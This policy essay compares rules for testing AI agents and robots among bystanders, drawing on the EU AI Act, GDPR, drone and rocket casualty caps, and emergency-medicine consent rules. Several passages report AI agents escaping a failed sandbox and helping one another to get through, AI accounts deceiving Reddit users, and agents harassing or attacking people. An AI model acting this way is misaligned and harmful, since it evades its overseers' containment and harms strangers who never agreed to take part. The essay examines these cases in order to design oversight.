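In the face-recognition trial, the GDPR is likely to protect the other visitors better than the AI Act. The GDPR generally forbids using biometric data to identify people unless they explicitly consent or a narrow exception applies. In guidelines adopted in 2020, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, considered a hotel that uses face recognition to spot important guests who have consented to it. The Board concluded that the system would be unlawful unless every other guest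 it scanned had consented too. By the same reasoning, the town hall trial would have to stop or move to a separate entrance.

The GDPR is more permissive about the guide robot's ordinary camera. A company can film without consent if it needs the footage for a legitimate interest that people's own interests do not outweigh. A public body can often rely on its official tasks instead. Both must tell people about the recording, usually with a sign they can see before entering the area. Large-scale, systematic monitoring of a public place also requires a written assessment of the risks to people's rights.

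These duties would have changed some of the robot field studies. In a European plaza, the Cornell team could not have justified leaving its wall cameras unannounced by arguing that a sign might influence people. A passer-by could also have objected to the recording or asked for the footage of her to be deleted. But the GDPR does not require an organisation to identify everyone it films just so they can exercise their rights, so she might have had to send a photograph of herself and say when she was there.

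Data protection law covers only a robot's use of personal data. If the robot kept no data that could identify anyone, the GDPR would not help a person it startled, delayed or knocked over.

### How a regulatory sandbox differs

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised programme in which an authority helps companies develop and test AI systems before they go on sale. It is unrelated to the software sandboxes that were supposed to confine OpenAI's agents. Some sandbox projects take place only in a laboratory, while others include tests on the public.

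Companies in a sandbox get legal advice and avoid administrative fines if they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. They remain liable for damage. If a sandbox project exposes the public to a high-risk system, it must still satisfy most of Article 60, including its consent requirement.

| | Article 60 test | Article 60a test | Public test in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
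| High-risk systems covered | Annex III uses; products such as medical devices and lifts | Vehicles, aircraft and machinery, if the state has a framework | Those the authority accepts |
| Official decision | Approval, or 30 days' silence | Agreed plan | Agreed plan |
| Time limit | Six months, plus six after notice | Six months, plus six after notice | The authority can relax the limit |
| Reversible results | Required | Not required by Article 60a | Required |
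| Consent of subjects | Required, except in some police tests | Required, except in some police tests | Required, except in some police tests |
| Data protection authority | No special role | No special role | Involved if the system uses personal data |

On the point in the last row, the sandbox is better for bystanders. If the town hall test had run in a sandbox, a data protection authority would probably have asked about the 2,000 other visitors before anyone switched on the camera.

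### The position in December 2026

Until July 2026, Article 60 was due to cover only Annex III systems. The wider testing provisions began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The amendments also gave each member state another year, until 2 August 2027, to open at least one sandbox.

The European Union has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. A company can therefore avoid the consent rule for now by calling its trial a launch. For example, it would need consent to test a recruitment program on applicants, but if it puts the same program on the market, Article 60 no longer applies and the high-risk requirements do not apply yet. A system put on the market before the deadline can also remain exempt from those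 requirements until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Act's bans, the GDPR and other laws still apply to an early launch.

Outsiders cannot readily count the tests that have begun, because entries in the database are not public by default. The lack of a public list is therefore not evidence that Article 60 is unused.

The Act requires the Commission to specify in detail what a testing plan must contain, and the July amendments kept this duty without setting a deadline. Article 96 lists topics on which the Commission must issue guidelines, but the list does not include real-world testing or the meaning of "subject". Authorities in the 27 member states could therefore treat the same test in a lobby differently.

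### Too loose or too burdensome

Critics disagree more about the AI Act as a whole than about its testing rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the Omnibus bought time but made mostly cosmetic changes. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry thinks the EU's wider deregulation is too slow, while digital-rights groups think it goes too far.

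Both sides can find some support in the testing rules. A company that wants to test in five countries must deal with five authorities, and a year is short for studying how a city adapts to a new system. The lack of a waiver also blocks harmless studies that depend on people not knowing the purpose in advance. A small company may reasonably feel that trying a system on 20 volunteers requires a lot of paperwork.

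Those who find the rules too loose can point to approval by silence, the closed database and Article 60a. That article directs authorities to remove practical obstacles to tests, including, where necessary, procedural rules on access to public infrastructure. Existing product laws are also set aside to the extent necessary to enable a test. Authorities might therefore treat a city's procedures for keeping test robots off a crowded square as an obstacle to remove.

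The rules require companies to do a lot for volunteers but much less for passers-by, who have not chosen to take part. Allowing a waiver for harmless studies would ease the burden on companies, and requiring a public notice for every test would reduce the gap in protection for passers-by. A notice costs little, and the authority that already has to approve the test plan could check the notice's wording.

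## Risk limits for people beneath drones and rockets

The AI Act protects test subjects but doesn't make clear who counts as one. European drone law instead defines an outsider, as anyone who has not both agreed to take part in a flight and learned how to stay safe. American rules limit how badly a small drone may injure someone and how many people a rocket launch may be expected to hurt. Operators can meet these limits without knowing who the people below are.

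### How a bystander becomes involved

Regulation 2019/947, in the consolidated text from EUR-Lex (2025), defines people as uninvolved if they are not participating in the drone operation or do not know the operator's instructions and safety precautions. An actor who agreed to appear in a drone film but missed the briefing is therefore uninvolved, as is a neighbour who has read the safety leaflet but is not taking part in the flight.

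According to *Who is an 'uninvolved person'?* from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), a person counts as involved only if she explicitly consents, for instance to the drone flying over her, and understands the risk. The operator or pilot must tell her what to do in an emergency, and she must be able to watch the drone and avoid it. In Britain, the CAA's *GM1 Article 2(18) Definitions* says the instructions must also cover unplanned behaviour by the drone. Concert audiences remain uninvolved, and under the European guidance a loudspeaker announcement or a line on the ticket is not enough to make them involved.

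A drone briefing must tell a volunteer about the danger, as an ordinary consent form does, and also leave her able to get out of the way.

In the EU's lowest-risk category of flights, a drone of up to 4 kilograms flown near people must normally stay 30 metres from anyone not involved in the flight, or 5 metres in a low-speed mode. This applies whether or not the flight is research, and regardless of whose data the operator keeps. Under a rule like this, the woman on the pavement would be an outsider in both the braking study and the swerving study. But a pavement robot could not stay 30 metres away from her and still do its job, so rules for robots that work among people need to limit harm as well as define who is an outsider.

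### How hard a drone may hit someone

Part 107 of the US federal aviation rules covers small drones. According to the text quoted by Rupprecht Law, a drone law practice, a pilot may fly over people who are directly participating, and over people under a roof or in a parked vehicle that gives reasonable protection. To fly over anyone else, the drone must meet the conditions of one of four categories.

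MTSU's *Task E. Operations Over People*, a university textbook, gives the weight limit for Category 1. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) text gives the injury limits for Category 2, and eCFR's *Category 3 operations* gives those for Category 3.

| Category | Main condition |
|---|---|
| 1 | The drone weighs no more than 250 grams |
| 2 | An impact injures less severely than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds of energy (15 joules) |
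| 3 | The same, with 25 foot-pounds (34 joules), and no flights over open-air gatherings |
| 4 | The drone has an airworthiness certificate |

A rigid 1-kilogram object hits the ground with about 15 joules of energy when dropped from 1.5 metres, and with up to 490 joules when dropped from 50 metres. Most drones of that weight therefore need a parachute, or soft parts that absorb the blow. The rule limits the injury rather than the drone's energy, so a drone that crumples on impact is allowed to carry more energy than a rigid one.

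Drones in the first three categories also cannot have exposed rotors that would cut skin. The FAA (2021) compared this rule to the federal approach to car windows, where facial cuts are treated as serious because they can disfigure people, even though they rank as fairly minor injuries.

These injury thresholds apply no matter how rarely a drone falls. A manufacturer can therefore test compliance in a laboratory before the drone flies over anyone, without waiting for years of accident data. But a drone that often fell on people and bruised them could still meet the thresholds, although the ban on safety defects should catch the worst designs.

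Part 107 normally requires the pilot to keep the drone in sight. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a new Part 108 for routine flights beyond that range. According to PolicyRisk's *FAA Considers Letting Drones Fly Beyond Their Operators’ Sight*, the proposal would restrict flights by population density and ban them over open-air gatherings. Congress gave the agency until 7 December 2026 to finish the rule. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the agency missed that date and that the text had been under White House review since July. Companies that fly drones beyond the pilot's sight still rely on waivers.

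Pilots' groups have mostly objected to the proposed right-of-way rules, under which some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to give way to drones. In its *APA Comments* (2025), the privacy group EPIC instead urged the FAA to consider surveillance of the people below. A drone could meet an injury threshold and still film every garden on its route.

### The cap on expected casualties

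Engineers cannot make a falling rocket stage harmless, so launch rules also limit how likely it is to hit someone. Since March 2026, all US commercial launch licensing has come under Part 450 of the aviation rules, according to the FAA (2026). Section 450.101, in eCFR's *Safety Requirements*, sets these limits for each launch:

| | Expected casualties in the whole group | Chance that any one person becomes a casualty |
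|---|---|---|
| The public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Staff of neighbouring operations | 2 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The group limit for the public excludes people in aircraft, who have a separate limit. *Risk Concepts, Metrics and Definitions* defines a casualty as someone who suffers an injury of level 3 ("serious") or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which doctors and car-safety researchers use.

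To find the expected number of casualties, E, an analyst lists the possible failures. For each failure i, the analyst multiplies its probability, pᵢ, by the average number of people it would hurt, nᵢ, and adds up the results:

E = p₁n₁ + p₂n₂ + p₃n₃ + …

Suppose an engine failure has a probability of 1 in 500 and would hurt 0.02 people on average, because the debris would probably land in the sea. It adds 0.00004 to the expected number of people hurt. A steering failure has a probability of only 1 in 10,000 but would hurt 0.5 people on average, so it adds 0.00005. If nothing else can go wrong, the total is 0.00009, just under the cap of 0.0001. The company could reduce the total by fixing the steering or by waiting until a nearby beach is empty.

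The individual limit prevents a company from concentrating the danger on a few people. Two residents of a house near the launch pad might each face a risk of 1 in 25,000. Together they would add only 0.00008 to the total, but each person's risk would be 40 times the individual limit. This limit determines the minimum size of the area a company must evacuate, according to a presentation by the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety.

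In an average, a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of hurting 100 people also counts the same as a 1-in-10,000 chance of hurting one, so the rules require extra protection against rare disasters. One way is to use a system that ends the flight if the rocket goes off course. Another is to show that any foreseeable failure, if it happened, would cause no more than 0.001 expected casualties.

Staff of neighbouring operations are people who do essential work at or next to the launch site and have been notified of the launch but are not involved in it. Without looser risk limits for them, one company's launch could force its neighbours to stop work. They fall between strangers and participants, since they know about the danger but did not choose it.

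### Where the numbers came from

In 1999 the FAA adopted its first cap, the US Air Force limit of 30 expected casualties per million launches, according to a proposal in the Federal Register (2014). The cap at first covered only debris, but the agency later applied the same figure separately to debris, toxic gas and blast waves.

The National Research Council's *Streamlining Space Launch Range Safety* (2000) calculated that, at 33 launches a year, the Air Force limit allowed about one casualty every 1,000 years. It found this consistent with limits on other involuntary risks to the public, and also compared it to commercial flights, which caused 22 deaths or serious injuries per million departures. The comparison with flights is weaker because most people hurt in plane crashes presumably chose to fly.

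In 2010, after more than 5,000 launches under the old limit, the Air Force moved to 100 per million for all three hazards together. The FAA followed with *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016). The new limit was only slightly higher than the three old limits of 30 combined, but a launch whose only hazard was debris could now impose more than three times as much risk. The FAA also expressed the limit to one significant figure, so a calculated risk of 149 per million would round down to 100 and pass. It expected the change to save industry and government between $8.3 million and $16.7 million, mainly by reducing the number of waivers.

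Seven companies and two individuals commented on the proposal. The public could take part in setting the limit, but people living under flight paths had little visible influence on it.

The FAA kept the individual limit, citing a flawless public safety record. It acknowledged that a few thousand launches without a casualty were to be expected at a risk of one in a million. By the rule of three, even 5,000 launches without a casualty would show only that the casualty rate was probably below 600 per million launches, 20 times the old collective limit, so confidence in the limits depends mostly on calculation.

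A cap on the risk from each launch also doesn't cap the total risk. Walsh reports in *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing* that the FAA authorised 204 commercial space operations in fiscal 2025 and forecasts 507 a year by 2036. If every operation used its full risk allowance, the expected rate would rise from one casualty in 49 years to one in about 20. Most operations probably use much less, but the National Research Council's reassuring figure of 1,000 years no longer applies.

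### A robot trial with 2,000 encounters

Suppose a university wants to test a delivery robot on a busy pavement and expects it to meet pedestrians 2,000 times. The city borrows the launch cap and allows 1 in 10,000 expected serious injuries for the whole trial. The permitted risk per encounter is

0.0001 / 2,000 = 0.00000005, or 5 in 100 million.

To show this by observation alone, the university would need 3 / 0.00000005 = 60 million encounters without a serious injury, as many as in 30,000 such trials. The university must therefore divide the risk into parts that it can measure or limit by design:

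risk per encounter = chance of contact × chance that contact causes serious injury.

If the robot completes 3,000 encounters with volunteers on a closed track without touching anyone, the rule of three puts the chance of contact per encounter below about 1 in 1,000. At most 1 in 20,000 contacts can then be allowed to cause a serious injury. The university can support that figure with speed and force limits, padding and crash tests. A 30-kilogram robot moving at 1 metre a second has 15 joules of kinetic energy, about the Category 2 threshold for drones. At half that speed it has less than 4 joules.

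Limiting the robot's collision energy is not enough if people fall over it. Suppose 1 contact in 100 makes somebody fall, and 1 fall in 20 causes a serious injury, such as a broken hip. Then 1 contact in 2,000 causes a serious injury, which is ten times too many. Slowing the robot further might not help, since people can trip over a stationary one. The university would do better to make the robot more visible or keep it away from crowded doorways. It must also count the risk to pedestrians who step into the road to avoid the robot.

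At a risk of 5 in 100 million per encounter, someone who meets the robot 20 times reaches the individual limit of one in a million. A newspaper seller who meets it 100 times would face five times the limit, so the robot would need another route or a lower risk per encounter.

The cap gives the city a number to check, unlike a requirement that risk be "minimal" or "reasonable". But a number chosen for a few hundred launches a year may be too generous for robots. If cities approved 10,000 trials a year and each used its full allowance, they would be accepting one serious injury a year on average. A company could also divide one trial into ten and claim ten allowances. A yearly cap would help with both problems. Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2020), a standard for US military test sites, sets a yearly cap of 0.003 expected casualties among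 the public.

### Why debris is easier to cap than deception

Falling debris follows known physics. An analyst can model where it will land, use population data to estimate who is there, and base an estimate of a new rocket's failure rate on the early flights of similar rockets. Even so, the Range Commanders Council's standard describes the probability of failure as usually the largest uncertainty for a new vehicle.

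Records of similar systems are a less reliable guide to the risks of AI agents. Using the other models' runs to predict Mythos 5's behaviour in the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation would have led to badly underestimating the danger.

Unlike debris, an agent can also search for a way through a barrier. OpenAI's agents found one and helped one another. The chance that a barrier fails therefore depends partly on the agent's goal, and one agent's success can make it more likely that others get through. A launch company can sometimes contain a rocket by ensuring that it lacks the energy to leave an area cleared of people. Software has no such range limit, so the nearest equivalent is to cut its connection to outsiders.

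Deception is a different problem because it may be planned. Launch analysts must give a planned impact a probability of one. The Zurich researchers' AI accounts likewise deceived Reddit users deliberately, so calculating the chance of a malfunction would have missed the main harm. There is also no accepted injury scale for confiding in an AI account that poses as a rape survivor. A regulator could cap the number of people deceived, but that would count a false name and an invented trauma equally. It would also fail to address the objection that the researchers needed those people for their results, whereas a launch company doesn't need anyone beneath its rocket.

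One part of the launch rules applies without an injury scale: a flight safety system must end the flight if the rocket crosses a set limit, or if the operator loses valid tracking data and the rocket could cross a limit by continuing. OpenAI's staff had no comparable rule when their monitoring tool raised an alarm in June.

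## What the cases share, and which standards could govern future tests

Before a flight, a launch company must show a regulator how many casualties it expects, but most testers in the earlier cases did not have to show anyone anything. The table compares eight tests that took place. It leaves out the US advice on non-subjects, the EU's testing rules, and the limits for drones and rockets because those are standards rather than tests.

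| Test | Who approved it | Who heard about it | Who could refuse | What limited the risk | Who could stop it | Who answered for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trash barrels, New York | A university review board and the plazas' managers | People interviewed afterwards | Interviewees, but not passers-by | Hidden operators and an automatic cut-off | The operators | The team had insurance |
| Delivery robots, Chicago | The city council | The public, through the council | Nobody on the pavement, though aldermen could limit routes | Low speed and remote operators | The companies, or the council by letting the pilot lapse | Unsettled |
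| Uber's car, Tempe | Uber | No pedestrians | Nobody outside Uber | A safety operator | The operator, Uber and the governor | The operator in court, Uber through a settlement |
| Humanoids at Figure (as alleged) | Managers | Staff | Staff, but only in serious danger | No formal procedures | Managers, or anyone using an uncertified emergency stop | No reported injury |
| AI comments, Reddit | The researchers, after non-binding advice | Moderators and members, afterwards | Nobody | The researchers read each comment | The researchers | The principal investigator received a warning |
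| AI Village's emails | Sage | Recipients, from the emails | Nobody | No check before sending | Sage | Sage changed its instructions |
| Security test, AISI | AISI | People affected, about a week later | Nobody | Isolation from AISI's own systems | AISI | AISI published its mistakes |
| Security test, OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face, a week after the intrusion | Nobody | A sandbox that failed | OpenAI | California is suing |

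In six of the eight tests, the people running the test had the final say on whether it went ahead. Only the Cornell team and the Chicago companies needed anyone else's permission, and their machines were slow. They needed it because of who they were and where they worked. No review board would have seen the plan for the trash barrels if a cleaning firm had run them, whereas a university's board could hardly have waived pedestrians' consent for a study of how they react to Uber's car.

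*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), a smaller study of how people related to an AI agent in nine group chats, also left the protection of participants up to the researchers. They worked through a company, so no review board had a mandate to oversee the study, and they chose to follow the Association of Internet Researchers' guidelines. Twelve of the roughly 15 to 20 people in the chats agreed to take part after reading what the study was about. The researchers treated people better than the Zurich team did, but nobody could have required them to.

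Testers also tended to protect themselves first. AISI ran its agents on virtual machines that were sealed off from its other systems but had an open connection to everyone else. No agent tried to break out of the virtual machines.

The cases are only partly comparable. Contact with strangers was the purpose of the Reddit experiment but an accident at AISI, so "who could refuse" means something slightly different in each. Figure's row relies on one side's account in a lawsuit. The table also cannot show how often tests go wrong, because most of these tests became known through an accident, a complaint or a leak in containment, and nobody counts the tests that pass unnoticed.

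### Asking each person

Individual consent leaves the decision with the person who bears the risk. Requiring it would have exposed the main fault of the Reddit experiment before the first comment was posted. It was also feasible there, since the forum could have asked for volunteers.

Consent can fail as a safeguard even where it is easy to get. Critics usually object that nobody can ask everyone on a public street, but Figure knew everyone in its workshop by name and could have asked them all in an afternoon. Employees who needed their wages and had not seen the impact tests might well have said yes, and their consent would not have made the robot hit any less hard. Tests therefore need a limit on risk as well as consent.

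### Limiting the risk instead

Limiting tests to minimal risk protects bystanders whom researchers cannot ask for consent. Review boards already apply this limit without knowing who will walk past, and the Cornell team learned something useful under it while placing little burden on strangers.

The Reddit experiment is a difficult case for this standard. The University of Zurich called the risks minimal, which may have been true for most readers if risk means the chance of injury or distress. But people objected to the deception itself, and a lack of measurable harm to readers does not make a false story about rape acceptable.

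A licensed cap on risk is better than the minimal-risk limit in that someone outside the company checks the risk figure before the test, and the figure can cover everyone exposed instead of one average person. A licensing authority would probably have asked Uber how its software handled pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

However, a licence requires an estimate, and a careful estimate for one AI agent can be badly wrong for the next. A licensing authority could have learned little about Mythos 5 from the clean record of five of the models in AISI's evaluation.

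### Keeping agents away from outsiders

If containment works, the tester does not need bystanders' consent or an estimate of harm. After its incident, AISI concluded that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Its later replication with simulated targets suggests that a contained test can reveal much of the same behaviour.

OpenAI's sandbox failed, but engineers can repair sandboxes. Delivery robots are a harder case for a ban on contact with bystanders, because their makers need to know how the robots behave among strangers. A ban would keep the robots on closed tracks until they went on sale. Pedestrians would then first encounter them as finished products, perhaps with nobody watching for faults.

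Containment can also be expensive. For *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), researchers gave agents harmless tasks, introduced ordinary errors and recorded how the agents misbehaved. They used isolated containers but let the agents reach the internet, since they could not afford to host a full copy of it. They also did not want to fill sites such as GitHub with made-up profiles. When peer reviewers asked, the researchers audited the outgoing connections and found no unauthorised contact with third parties. Few tests need a copy of the whole internet, and audits like this could become routine without a large budget.

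### Asking a community

A council or union can refuse a test or set conditions, and can consider effects that injury scales don't measure. Jaidka and Ahmed note that research rules built on individual consent may not cover harm to a community's shared norms, such as the expectation that other members of a forum are people.

The blocked ramp in Pittsburgh is the hardest case for collective consent, because even a well-informed majority has no right to agree on Emily Ackerman's behalf to leave her in the road. AI agents add another difficulty, since the strangers they reach may have no representatives. AISI could not have sought collective consent from open-source maintainers, for example, because no council has the authority to answer for them all.

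### The exception for emergency medicine

Since 1996, the US Food and Drug Administration has let review boards approve some emergency medical trials without patients' consent. A patient who arrives unconscious after a car crash cannot agree to a trial, and may die while the doctor waits for a relative. Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E* contrasts this exception with the Common Rule's general waiver, which is available only for research that poses minimal risk, and describes the emergency exception as one in which the community in essence "consents".

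The conditions are in section 50.24 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*). Patients must be in a life-threatening situation for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the trial must offer them a prospect of direct benefit. Consent must be infeasible, partly because researchers have no reasonable way to tell in advance who will qualify. This is Mollen's identification problem, and US drug law has recognised it for decades.

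Several duties take the place of consent:

- Before the trial, researchers consult representatives of the communities where it will take place and from which its patients will come.
- They publish the plans, risks and expected benefits beforehand, and the results afterwards.
- An independent committee monitors the data.
- If time allows, researchers try to reach a legal representative who can consent or, failing that, a relative who can object.
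- They tell the patient or family about the trial as soon as feasible, and explain that the patient can leave it without penalty.

Two less prominent provisions would suit tests of autonomous agents. A company must file a new application for such a trial, rather than amend an existing one, even if the trial uses the same drug. If a board refuses a trial, the company must promptly tell the FDA and every other board considering a substantially equivalent one. Under the same duty, a robot company whose plan was rejected in one city would have to disclose the refusal when it proposed the plan in another.

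The level of risk accepted in such medical trials is harder to justify in tests around bystanders, because a dying patient may be saved by the treatment under test, while a pedestrian gains nothing from crossing in front of a prototype. Testers could adopt the procedure without claiming the same permission to expose people to serious danger.

### How well consultation works

People's approval depends heavily on what researchers ask them. Feldman, Hey and colleagues (2019), in *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials*, collected surveys of 42,448 people about 27 trials:

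| Question | Approval |
|---|---|
| Is research without consent acceptable in principle? | 58.4% |
| Would you accept a family member's enrolment? | 68.6% |
| Would you accept your own enrolment? | 73.0% |
| May the trial take place in your community? | 86.5% |

Different people answered different questions, so some of the variation in answers may come from who was asked. Even so, a city would be more likely to get a favourable answer about test cars if it asked only whether they may use its streets. The FDA has not said how much approval is enough.

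The surveys also underrepresented the people most likely to end up in a trial. Men made up 66% of patients enrolled under the exception but 43% of survey respondents. African Americans made up 29% of patients at US sites and 17% of US respondents, where race was known. Groups with more men or more African American respondents were less likely to approve, so the surveys probably overstated support among those at risk. A delivery company that surveyed its customers could easily make the same mistake by including too few wheelchair users.

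Who holds the meeting also matters. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic held four focus groups, with 27 people in total, for *Community Consultation for Planned Emergent Use Research*. All the groups supported the study, but the one held at another local health provider was more sceptical of research than the three held at Mayo. Better recruitment may help, since *Exception from informed consent trials* (2021) found that consultation campaigns on social media were representative of the communities they targeted.

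Consultation seldom reaches the people a trial later enrols. In one trial, air ambulance crews gave plasma to badly injured patients. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* (Campwala, Guyette and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 93 patients and relatives from the Pittsburgh site. None recalled hearing of the trial through the consultation, and none had known they could request a bracelet to opt out. About 9% said they would have used one. Forgetting may explain some of this, since the typical interview took place three and a half years after enrolment, and nearly half of those interviewed had forgotten the enrolment itself.

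Yet 90% were glad that they or their relative had been in the trial. This is encouraging, but most of those eligible were not interviewed, and the treatment had saved lives, a benefit pedestrians would not get from a test of an autonomous agent. When the interviewer asked respondents to imagine that the treatment had not saved lives, support for using the exception in this trial fell from 82% to 72%.

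On this evidence, consultation can improve a study's design and alert a review board to objections, but it cannot replace the agreement of the people affected. Testers on pavements have an advantage over emergency doctors because most bystanders are conscious and can read a sign. Online, the nearest equivalent of the bracelet would be a list of addresses that test agents may not contact, but Rob Pike could have used it only if he had known it existed.

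### When the model changes

A permit for a drug trial covers a particular drug, but the permission AISI gave itself covered a method of testing and did not change as the models became more capable. Testers could adopt the rule on separate applications and seek new approval whenever they change the model, give it new tools or switch off its filters.

That approval could rest partly on a contained trial with simulated outsiders. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300 runs without an incident to conclude with 95% confidence that the incident rate is below 1 in 100, and about 3,000 to conclude that it is below 1 in 1,000. AISI's whole evaluation had 122 runs, so even the first target would be a burden for a public institute, though it would be a small expense for OpenAI, which launched tens of thousands of agents. The trial could screen out the worst models early, but it could not show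 how the others would treat real people, since a model may treat them differently from simulated ones.

New models arrive every few months, so testers will object that a slow review would leave each one untested until it was nearly obsolete. AISI's experience gives some idea of the delay. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and resumed most evaluation activity about two months later. AISI used the pause to overhaul its security, which it should not have to repeat for every model. A reviewer could also work to a deadline, provided that silence counted as refusal, which it does not under the EU's Article 60.

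Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, an American bill, comes close to this idea. It would require secure testing of advanced models before deployment, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). But the developer would still decide whether its own test is secure.

### When the harm happens somewhere else

A city can inspect tests on its own pavements, but an agent tested in London may deceive someone in Brazil. An agent can also harm people through persuasion alone. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes an agent whose operator tells it to keep customers from cancelling. The agent finds that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. The operator, who meant no harm, may be the last to find out about the harassment.

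Live monitoring can catch some of this. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), agents looked for weaknesses in a real organisation's network while a researcher watched every session and could end it immediately. The team treated any system outside an approved list as off limits, including the organisation's other machines and its suppliers' systems, so the researcher did not have to guess what an agent intended. Nobody could watch OpenAI's agents individually, so software would have to do the first check, and an alarm should halt a run until someone has shown that the run is safe.

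A stranger also needs to know whose agent has contacted her. The AI LEAD Act, a US bill, contains a possible model. According to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, foreign developers would have to name a US representative to receive legal papers, and the attorney general would keep a public register. A similar register could give each tester a number for its agents to show in every message. Showing the number would spoil studies that depend on people not knowing that an AI is writing, but in those cases the tester could give it to the forum's moderators instead. An anonymous operator, like the one whose agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, would ignore the register unless websites refused accounts without a number.

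Public demands for prompt notice have grown. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that on 9 October 2026 a White House task force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences. Warner's bill would instead set up a voluntary reporting system. A deadline helps only if the notice reaches the right person, and OpenAI's warning to Services Australia at first did not. People who may be enrolled in research without their consent care about prompt notice too. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* describes nine town halls where the 156 attendees broadly supported the trial but stressed that patients should be told promptly that they were in it.

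### Paying people who never took part

To win damages, a bystander usually has to find the tester, prove carelessness and show a loss worth suing over. Besides the SAFE AI Act, several proposals of 2026 would make this easier:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make agents' operators and developers liable for hacking, in both civil and criminal law, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.
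- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would make developers of the most advanced models pay for catastrophic harm even if the victim cannot prove a defect.
- A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would bar companies from arguing that an AI "acted on its own".

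Recent incidents have also renewed the argument in Europe over who pays for harm during testing, and the proposed AI Liability Directive was withdrawn, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing law would work better than new rules, Eastland reports, but legal experts doubt that it is strong enough and point to the lack of precedents. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees serious gaps in existing law, especially for developers.

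A stronger right to sue might help Hugging Face, but it would probably not help a maintainer who lost only an afternoon. The institute's rule for catastrophic harm would not help her either, and it exempts universities and organisations that only deploy a model.

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares lawsuits with two alternatives: governments could give companies immunity in exchange for outside audits and openness, or set up a scheme that pays victims without deciding who was at fault. Immunity would serve bystanders poorly, because they would lose their claims in exchange for an audit they never asked for. No-fault payment suits small losses much better. If a tester owed 20 maintainers $100 an hour for five hours each, the bill would be $10,000, a fortieth of the value of the computing credits that METR used to investigate OpenAI's agents.

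Such small sums would not make a large company careful, and some companies might treat them as a fee for using strangers. A scheme should therefore let people sue over serious harm, which workers' compensation generally does not. It would also need money for cases when nobody can find the operator. Many countries have a fund for people hit by uninsured drivers, which insured drivers pay for, and testers could finance a similar one.
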